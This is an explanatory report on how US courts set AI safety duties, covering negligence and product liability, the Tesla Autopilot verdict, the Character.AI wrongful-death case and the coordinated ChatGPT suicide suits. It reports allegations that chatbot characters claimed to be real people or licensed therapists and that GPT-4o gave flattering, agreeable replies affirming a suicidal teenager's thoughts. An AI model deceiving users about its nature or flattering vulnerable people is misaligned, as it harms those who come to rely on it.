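# Courts as the Place Where AI Safety Duties Are Set

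## How courts and legislatures create safety duties

In the United States, lawsuits determine much of what AI developers owe the public. Families sue over deaths and injuries, campaign groups sue over risks, and state attorneys general (each state's chief legal officer) sue over business practices. AI companies and the federal government also sue states to block their AI laws. These cases are about safety duties. A safety duty is any legal obligation on an AI developer to prevent, reduce or warn of harm.

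A legislature can write a safety duty into a statute and set whom it covers and when it takes effect. A court can also recognise one when deciding who pays for an injury that has already happened. Judges built most of American injury law, or tort law, case by case. Nearly all of it is state law, so the rules in Florida differ somewhat from those in California.

### Negligence

A person who sues for negligence has to prove four things. The first is that the defendant owed a duty of care to someone in the plaintiff's position. The second is that the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken. The third is that the breach caused the harm, which means that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is close enough to hold the defendant responsible (proximate cause), usually because the harm was foreseeable.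 The fourth is that the plaintiff suffered real damage.

Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries mostly decide whether the defendant breached it. A ruling that a certain kind of company owes a duty matters outside the case because later judges can cite it, whereas a jury's finding that a company was careless applies only to that company.

In 1947 the federal appeals judge Learned Hand gave a formula for deciding how much care is enough, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A precaution is required when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would lower the risk without removing it, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

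A hypothetical chatbot has one million users, each with a two-in-a-million chance per year of serious harm through a conversation about suicide. If each such harm is valued at $5 million, the expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.000002 × $5 million, or $10 million a year. A safeguard that detects these conversations and refers the user to a crisis line would halve the risk, preventing $5 million in expected losses a year. It costs $2 million, counting both engineers' time and the annoyance of users it interrupts for no reason. Because the safeguard costs less than the losses it would prevent, a developer that leaves it out is negligent under the formula. Paying staff to read every flagged conversation as well would cost $8 million a year and halve the remaining risk. That would prevent only $2.5 million in expected losses a year, so the formula does not require it.

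Real cases seldom come with such numbers. Judges usually tell jurors only to ask what a reasonable company would have done, and judges and lawyers use the formula mainly to argue about the answer. For a new product, P is the difficult term, because often only the developer has the data needed to estimate it.

### Defective products and missing warnings

Strict product liability drops the question of carelessness. The maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it does, however hard the maker tried. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a case about Tesla's driver-assistance software, Judge Beth Bloom listed what a plaintiff must show under Florida law: a product, made by the defendant, with a defect or an unreasonably dangerous condition, which proximately caused an injury.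 (Whether a chatbot is a product at all was a central question in the first chatbot ruling, on Character.AI.)

A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, while a design defect is a flaw in the design shared by every unit. Courts have two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, jurors ask whether the product was as safe as ordinary buyers would expect, both in its intended use and in other uses that the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, they ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Florida plaintiffs may use either test or both.

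The risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula, and a plaintiff who relies on it must show a workable alternative design. Advertising matters more under the consumer-expectation test because it shapes what people expect. Neither test makes the manufacturer liable for every accident. A Florida statute requires jurors to judge a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer built the product, so they would compare a 2019 car with other 2019 cars.

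The maker of a well-designed product can still be liable for failing to warn users of a risk it knew or should have known about. The warning must be clear and strong enough to make a reasonable person take care. A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger or one the user already understood. In Florida, a user who never read an inadequate warning generally cannot show that it caused the injury, unless the inadequacy is what kept the user from reading it.

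### From complaint to appeal: Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and went 62. When he dropped his phone and bent down for it, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

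Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in a Florida state court in April 2021. Tesla moved the case to federal court, as a defendant often may when the parties come from different states, but the federal judge still had to apply Florida's injury law. Angulo's own suit was later combined with it. Their complaint, which had no binding force, alleged design defect, failure to warn, manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation (carelessly telling someone a falsehood).

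A defendant's first chance to end a case is the motion to dismiss, which argues that the claims fail even if the alleged facts are true. California state courts call it a demurrer. A judge who denies the motion decides only that the claims may go on, and nothing has been proved yet. A trial judge's ruling also binds only the parties to the case, so other judges, even in the same courthouse, need not follow it.

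Another Autopilot suit ended in a settlement, which binds only the parties who sign it and sets no precedent. In February 2023, a Model S hit a fire truck standing across a California highway, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. In May 2025, a federal judge dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed facts but let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation continue. Tesla then settled on confidential terms and so avoided a jury trial, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report. The case ended without a decision on whether Tesla had defrauded anyone.

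If a case continues, the next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents and data from the other and question witnesses under oath. Discovery doesn't create law, but it produces a lot of information. In Benavides, it emerged that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He frequently cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and driving off with Autopilot back on. Tesla had the records but did not significantly restrict his use. Before the crash, the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but gave McGee no warning of them. Tesla's surveys indicated that a significant number of consumers thought "Autopilot" meant that a car could drive itself.

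Before trial, the judge can still grant summary judgment, which ends any claim on which no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. In June 2025, Bloom granted it on two of the four claims. Bloom rejected the manufacturing claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car departed from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs had argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not yet settled how to classify them, but Bloom called this argument "specious". The misrepresentation claim failed because the two victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

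The other two claims survived. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause, and he had admitted that he knew stopping at the sign was his job and that he was looking down. Bloom answered that an injury can have several proximate causes, and that jurors could find that Autopilot's design had led drivers, including McGee, to rely on it too much. On warnings, Tesla said that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether the risk of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. McGee had testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

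The order has no binding force outside the case, but courts do draw on rulings like it in other cases. Bloom cited the Character.AI decision, then five weeks old, on what happens when a user already knows about a risk. She also declined to follow Tesla v. Banner, a February 2025 decision by a Florida appeals court in another Autopilot case. That court had refused to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages, partly because it considered the technology state of the art. Bloom noted that it had ruled at an earlier stage and on a less developed record.

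The trial ended in August 2025 with jurors putting 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. They set compensatory damages, which make up for the loss, at about $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. They added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant.

| Part of the award | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation, Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million (33%) |
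| Compensation, Benavides Leon's side | $59 million | $19.5 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million (all) |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation, not McGee's. The plaintiffs had already sued McGee separately and settled, as Fortune (2025) reported. The punitive award is not reduced in this way because it punishes Tesla's own conduct. To grant it, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which in Florida car cases means a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

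A verdict binds the parties once the judge enters judgment on it, and the loser can ask the same judge to set it aside. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) argues, as a fallback, that the award exceeds a Florida statute's cap on punitive damages of three times compensation. Tesla would multiply only its own net share of the compensation, which gives a cap of about $128 million and a total near $170 million. Multiplying the full $129 million would give a cap of $387 million and leave the award unchanged, about $72 million higher than under Tesla's method. Tesla also argued that constitutional due process limits punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages, for a total of about $85 million. In February 2026, Judge Bloom denied the motion, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Carrier Management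 (2026) reported.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. It also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. An appeal is the first stage at which a case like this can set law for people outside it, because a published opinion would bind every federal trial court in the three states. The Florida Supreme Court would still have final authority over what Florida law is.

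### What another carmaker could read from the verdict

Jurors don't give reasons for a verdict, so it is hard to turn into an engineering instruction. The plaintiffs had pointed to three flaws in the car: it had no geofencing (location-based limits) to keep Autopilot off roads like Card Sound, it checked for hands on the wheel instead of watching the driver with a camera, and it did not brake for objects outside its lane. Tesla asked for a new trial if any one of the theories before the jury lacked support, a request based on the assumption that nobody can tell which one the jurors accepted.

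If the law had required a geofence for every driver-assistance system, almost the whole industry would have been in breach in 2019. By Tesla's count, more than 70 models had such systems that year, and only the Cadillac CT-6 had geofencing. On these grounds, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other industry groups warn in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that "novel duties" will deter manufacturers from offering safety features at all.

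That reading is probably too broad. Bloom relied on facts particular to Tesla when letting the case reach a jury. These included the name Autopilot and the chief executive's statements that cars with it were safer than human drivers. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, had also recommended limiting such systems to the conditions for which their makers designed them. A cautious carmaker would conclude that it is dangerous to let a system run outside the limits in its own manual, especially after a safety agency has objected and while the company markets the system as capable of more.

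But this is a forecast of what jurors will punish. No court has made it a rule, and the next jury may decide differently. An earlier jury cleared Tesla in another Autopilot death, though Benavides was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

Tesla changed its behaviour after the verdict, settling at least four more Autopilot suits in the next six months, by Electrek's count. It also dropped the name "Autopilot" because of a separate case, in which a California judge found the marketing misleading under state law and Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its sales in the state.

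### Duties written in advance

A statute creates a duty without waiting for an injury. Legislators specify who must do what, when the duty takes effect, who enforces it and what the penalty is for a breach. The duty then binds every company that meets the statute's definition, including those that have never hurt anyone or been sued. Legislators can also narrow duties that courts have created. Florida Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in limited circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, though Electrek notes that its sponsor can file it again.

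A company that faces a credible threat of enforcement can challenge a statute without first breaking it. This lawsuit is called a pre-enforcement challenge. Because it may take years, the company usually asks at once for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct or enforcement while the case is pending. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money cannot repair, how the hardships to each side compare, and what serves the public interest. An injunction binds the officials whom the company sued. Since the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in Trump v. CASA, federal judges generally may not make an injunction broader than the plaintiffs need, so a competitor that stayed out of the suit may still have to obey the law. A preliminary injunction is also provisional, and the judge can still rule against the company in the final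 decision.

Challengers often argue that federal law preempts, or displaces, a state rule. Preemption applies if Congress has expressly said so, if Congress has taken over regulation of the whole field, or if the state rule conflicts with federal law, either because nobody could obey both or because the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do. Defendants also raise preemption in injury suits, since a damages award rests on state law too.

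Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others by barring courts from treating the services as its publisher or speaker. A person defamed by a post can therefore sue its author but usually not the platform. The defence is valuable because it can end a case on a motion to dismiss, before the parties gather evidence. It does not cover content that the service itself created or helped to develop. Lawyers can argue that a chatbot's answers fall outside the statute because the chatbot composes them, or that they fall within it because the chatbot responds to a user's prompt and draws on patterns in text that other people wrote.

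The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and judges apply it with different degrees of strictness, called levels of scrutiny. A law that singles out speech for its content generally faces strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech without regard to its content, and to most limits on advertising. It requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Judges are more lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. Under rational-basis review, the standard for ordinary regulation of business conduct, any plausible reason for the law is enough. Litigants therefore fight hardest over which level applies, because a company that persuades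 a judge that a chatbot law regulates content is usually close to winning an injunction.

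## The Character.AI case: whether a chatbot is a product and its output speech

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing her, describes the case in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. Garcia also sued the company's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She filed in federal court in Orlando, where the judge had to apply Florida's injury law, as in the Tesla case.

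Users of Character.AI exchange messages with "characters", which are chatbots playing fictional people, celebrities or roles such as a teacher. A large language model, a system trained on text to reply in ordinary language, generates the characters' messages. Users can create their own characters by supplying a name and a description, but Garcia alleged that the company's programming and training data still had the most influence on how those characters behaved.

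By her account, Setzer began using the app in April 2023 and talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with a character. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

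The defendants moved to dismiss. Judge Anne Conway let every claim but one go forward in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which she issued on May 21. She had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, and no jury ever tested them.

### Whether the app is a product

Strict product liability requires a product, and the defendants said that Character.AI was a service. Florida law did not clearly settle the question. The state's Supreme Court follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, which lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but never defines the word. Judges elsewhere have mostly refused to treat words and ideas as products. A federal court in Connecticut, for instance, rejected a product liability claim from a mother who said that a video game had inspired a player to stab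 her son. Courts have split on whether social media platforms are products.

Conway drew on a 2022 ruling by a Florida trial judge involving the ride-hailing company Lyft. A man struck by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a flaw in the app itself rather than from ideas expressed in it.

Garcia's complaints were more mixed. Some concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content, and the company had programmed characters to use human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app". The holding does not cover claims that arise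 from ideas or expressions within the app.

Conway held that the app is a product, but only for claims about its design. She did not find it defective, and she did not hold that everything a character writes is part of the product. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, accurately reports that the holding is limited to design claims. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers instead say that the core issue is whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product.

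The condition is harder to apply than it looks because Setzer was harmed, if at all, by conversations. Conway reasoned that the conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", which Garcia would have had to prove at trial for each feature. The app had no age check, for example, but it was open to 12-year-olds, so finding out that a user was 14 would have helped only if the company had also treated minors differently. The human mannerisms Garcia cited are also hard to classify, because they included both an ellipsis that imitated typing, which is part of the interface, and sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh", which are text that the model wrote.

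Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the distinction is "illusory". In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that designing an app is a form of expression. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, since the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. That last argument has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with sexual material harmful to minors, though the Court did not approve such checks for every kind of service.

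### Negligence, warnings and the dismissed claim

To rule on the negligence claim, Conway had to decide whether the defendants owed Setzer a duty of care. Under Florida law, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide, but a hospital that takes custody of a patient is an exception. Garcia conceded that the defendants did not have physical custody of her son. She argued that their control over the app was enough, but cited no legal authority for this.

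Conway based the duty on a broader rule from McCain v. Florida Power, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision. Under McCain, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others has a duty to lessen that risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken, if they can control it. Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers. Conway wrote that they created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing the app to the public.

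This is the closest the order comes to a general safety duty for AI developers. Conway did not tie the duty to the distinction between design and content, and a developer could hardly avoid it by calling its chatbot a service. But she discussed it in only a few sentences. She referred to the defendants as a group, without explaining how Google had released anything, and she did not have to decide how much care would have been enough.

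She also let Garcia pursue negligence per se, a theory under which breaking a safety statute counts as negligence. The statute Garcia cited bars simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. Neither side had offered more than conclusory statements on whether text conversations could amount to that, so Conway left the question open.

On failure to warn, the defendants objected that Garcia had not claimed that she monitored her son's technology or read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to allege a history of heeding warnings. She found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Goldman asks whether a warning would have reached Garcia, since her son was the user, and she would probably have had to answer that at trial.

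Garcia also sued under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair business practices, alleging that many characters insisted they were real people and that others posed as licensed therapists. Conway noted that Garcia had alleged that her son believed the characters were real, but not that he believed the therapists were licensed. Conway let the claim proceed on the first allegation, along with an unjust enrichment claim over his subscription fees and personal data.

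The claim that failed was intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct. In Florida this typically means offensive physical contact, and Setzer had interacted with the characters only through his phone and other devices. Conway added that the conduct was directed at Setzer and that his mother was not present. On that reasoning, hardly any parent in Florida could bring such a claim over a chatbot's messages to their child.

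### Google as a supplier

Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, a conversational model, while working at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to found Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google began supplying the new company with cloud computing. In August 2024, after Setzer's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the company's model and rehired both founders.

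Google did not run the app, so Garcia argued that it was liable as the maker of a component. In Florida, a component maker is liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective. Conway said it would not be enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips in Google's cloud.

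Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. As evidence of knowledge, Conway cited internal research in which Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. The main obstacle to showing substantial help was Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists who used its platform like everyone else. Conway distinguished the case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

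Google rejected this account. A spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025).

Goldman worries that any company offering a language model for others to build on could now be strictly liable for whatever they build. He argues that developers would then keep their models to themselves, further concentrating the industry. But the allegations against Google were unusual. Few suppliers have employed their customer's founders, rejected those founders' earlier chatbot on safety grounds and later hired them back. A company that merely sells access to a model could distinguish itself on most of these facts. It would be more exposed if a court found that the model itself was a defective part, because the supplier's involvement in the finished app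 would then not matter. Conway did not have to make that finding. Goldman also points out that later evidence might have shown that someone at Google dealt with the employees' concerns after 2021, which would undercut the claim that Google knew of a defect.

### The speech defence

The defendants' main argument, if accepted, would have ended the case no matter how badly the app was designed. They started from the premise that the First Amendment limits damages awards as well as statutes, because a court that makes someone pay for speech is using government power against it. A few categories of speech, including incitement and obscenity, are not protected in this way, but the defendants said the characters' messages fell into none of them.

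The defendants then relied on decades of failed lawsuits over songs, games and broadcasts. Families had blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. In 1979 a federal court in Florida refused to hold broadcasters responsible for a boy who was allegedly addicted to violent television and imitated it. A Texas court likewise refused to hold a music company responsible in 1997, fearing that a duty to police recordings would leave only the blandest music on sale. Courts have protected films in the same way. The defendants argued that a chatbot deserved the same protection because the Supreme Court had held in 2011, in a case about video games, that the basic principles of free speech do not change with the medium.

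They invoked the rights of the app's users, who they said were entitled to receive the characters' speech. Garcia answered that a company cannot assert other people's rights. Conway disagreed, citing a case in which a beer vendor had challenged an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men the vendor could not sell to. In *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Clay Calvert (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because a court that looks only at the listener need not decide whether the speaker is the chatbot or its makers.

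The argument also depended on the premise that what the characters write is speech at all. Conway said that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media. Conway thought it mattered *how* the app resembled games and social media, because courts had protected games for communicating ideas and platforms for making expressive choices about what to carry.

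Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett thought that an algorithm written to remove a particular message carries out a human choice. She was less sure about a platform that relies on an AI tool to determine which content is "hateful" and remove it, because then nobody with First Amendment rights may have chosen which views to exclude. Conway found Character.AI's output closer to this second example "at this stage of the litigation" and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

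The judge left open whether the chatbot's output is speech. Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, still announced the decision as the first ruling "that AI chat is not speech". The headline of the Courthouse News report and the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) made similar claims. The company's spokesperson said, more accurately, that the court was not yet ready to rule on all of the company's arguments. The defendants could have raised the First Amendment defence again once the evidence was in.

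The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, thought even this hesitation was a mistake. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that arranging words into an intelligible message is speech, whoever holds the rights to it. FIRE sees human expression on both sides of the chatbot, because the developer selects training material and tunes the model to produce the replies it wants, and the user steers the conversation. It argues that if a fan's conversation with an actor dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character is protected, the same conversation with a chatbot should be too. FIRE adds that Barrett was writing only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different.

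FIRE's lawyers have a strong argument here. Barrett was discussing the removal of other people's posts, which is quite different from composing a reply. Barrett's question about human choice also does not fit well with the right that Conway had just let the company assert. A reader can have an interest in a text even if no person chose its words, and Conway did not explain why that choice should matter so much.

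FIRE also points to defamation suits against AI companies over chatbots' false statements, since a statement that is not speech cannot defame anyone. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The comparison supports FIRE's view that chatbot output is speech, but it also shows that a company can be liable for speech, because defamation is one of the categories the First Amendment does not protect.

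Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, agrees with FIRE that the First Amendment covers chatbot output. He expects that most injury claims, including those for negligence, would then fail unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement. Garcia's side would answer that her claims were about design. A court could accept that every message was speech and still ask why a 14-year-old received it, or why he had no way to report it.

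That answer works better for some features than for others. A company can add an age check or a reporting button without changing what its characters write. Stopping characters from stuttering or insisting that they are human changes their words, so the speech defence is much stronger there. Some judges would reject the answer even for the easier features. In April 2025 a federal judge in Illinois, ruling on claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, rejected the idea that its makers could fix the features without changing the content. He compared it to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers. The comparison works well for features that hold a player's attention, but an age check seems more like a rule about who may buy the book.

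### What changed without a judgment

A defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so Character Technologies asked Conway to permit an early appeal on the speech question. FIRE filed a brief in support in June 2025. FIRE's lawyers warned that the first ruling on a new technology can determine the law for decades, as a 1997 appeals decision about America Online had done for Section 230. Conway did not discuss Section 230 in her order. The parties settled before any appeals court had ruled on the speech question.

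Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The companies also agreed to settle related suits by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose any payment. In a joint statement with Garcia's law firm, quoted by Calvert, Character.AI said it would continue its safety efforts for teenagers and press the rest of the industry to adopt similar standards. The statement included no specific measure that anyone had to take.

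The company had already restricted minors' use of the app while the case was pending. By May 2025 it barred users under 14 and directed people to a crisis line if they typed certain phrases, as Courthouse News reported. It also introduced parental controls. In late 2025 it stopped everyone under 18 from having open-ended chats. No court ordered any of these changes. The ban on open-ended chats goes beyond the design changes that Garcia's complaint most obviously called for, such as an age check or a content filter, which would have left teenagers with some version of the product.

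In the Tesla case, Judge Bloom cited Conway's order only on a routine point about warnings. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* treats the order as extending the social media rulings to chatbots. Defendants continue to contest both of its main points. In May 2026, in a father's suit over his son's suicide, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense to a widow's claim over a mass shooting.

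Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), so the lawsuits were at most part of the cause. At an auction in December, an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the app and its models with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million, according to Character Technologies' announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A Delaware court was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

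The company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with injury claims against the company will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer. The chief executive said the new owner is committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. Conway's rulings would not require the new owner to keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors.

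## The coordinated ChatGPT cases: what a defective language model would be

The Character.AI case ended before Garcia had to prove that the app was defective. More than a dozen plaintiffs in California are now trying to prove the same about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Most blame GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in May 2024.

The first and best known of these cases is Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

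### How the cases came before one judge

Ten weeks later, two of the groups behind Garcia's suit, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law (then the Tech Justice Law Project), filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concerned suicides, and the other three came from people who had survived but said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. The lawyers asked for a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge handles similar lawsuits from several California courts. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it.

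Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which lists 12 cases. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 after the hearing, but Murphy left one out because he had no information that its lawyers had given proper notice. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported an "initial batch" of 10. The cases became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and Murphy's order paused them all, including the Raines' case, which had been ahead of the others, until a coordination judge took over.

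That judge is now Ethan Schulman. In August 2026 he appointed four lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that four more suits followed on October 14 and that Tech Justice Law expects them to join the proceeding. That would bring the total to at least 16, and probably more, since other families sued in between. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on December 1, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. There was no report by then of a trial date, a pending motion or a ruling on a demurrer.

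Coordination lets Schulman decide a shared legal question once. He would not have to try the cases together and could start with a bellwether trial. Any appeal would go to California's First Appellate District, and a published opinion from that court would bind trial judges throughout the state. The plaintiffs could also obtain a safety duty more directly. The Raines want damages and an order compelling safeguards, as does the mother who brought the suit in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The safeguards the Raines want include age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

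### The alleged defects

Conway's ruling in Garcia covered only claims about an app's design, so plaintiffs have a strong reason to frame their claims as design claims. *AI Product Liability* (K&L Gates, 2026) observes that they are recasting "bad outputs" as allegations about AI architecture. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson PC) makes four main allegations of this kind. The table lists each one with the safer course the complaint proposes or implies and the evidence likely to matter.

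| Alleged defect | Safer course | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, on by default, kept personal details and used them to deepen Adam's reliance | Use what the system remembers to recognise a crisis | Internal experiments in which memory increased dependence | Logs in which memory had little effect on the harmful replies |
| Agreeable replies affirmed whatever he expressed | Train the model to challenge or redirect harmful thoughts | Other versions of the model responding more safely to the same messages | Other versions responding no better |
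| ChatGPT did not end dangerous conversations | Refuse, refer the user to help and stop | Working detection tools that OpenAI chose not to use | High error rates, or clinical evidence that stopping does harm |
| OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week | Complete the planned tests, including long conversations | Schedules, staff messages and faults that later tests found | Proof that fuller testing would not have caught the fault |

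The Raines' lawyers object that ChatGPT remembered too much about Adam, and also that it treated each new request as innocent despite everything he had told it. These complaints seem to conflict, but they could both be true if OpenAI used memory to personalise replies and left it out of its safety checks. To prove that, the Raines would need internal records of how the two systems worked together.

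For the agreeable replies, Edelson PC relies on OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The same admission appears in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). It is weaker evidence in Raine than it looks, because OpenAI was explaining why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. The admission shows how training on users' short-term approval can make a model flatter people, but the Raines still have to show that the earlier version had the same fault.

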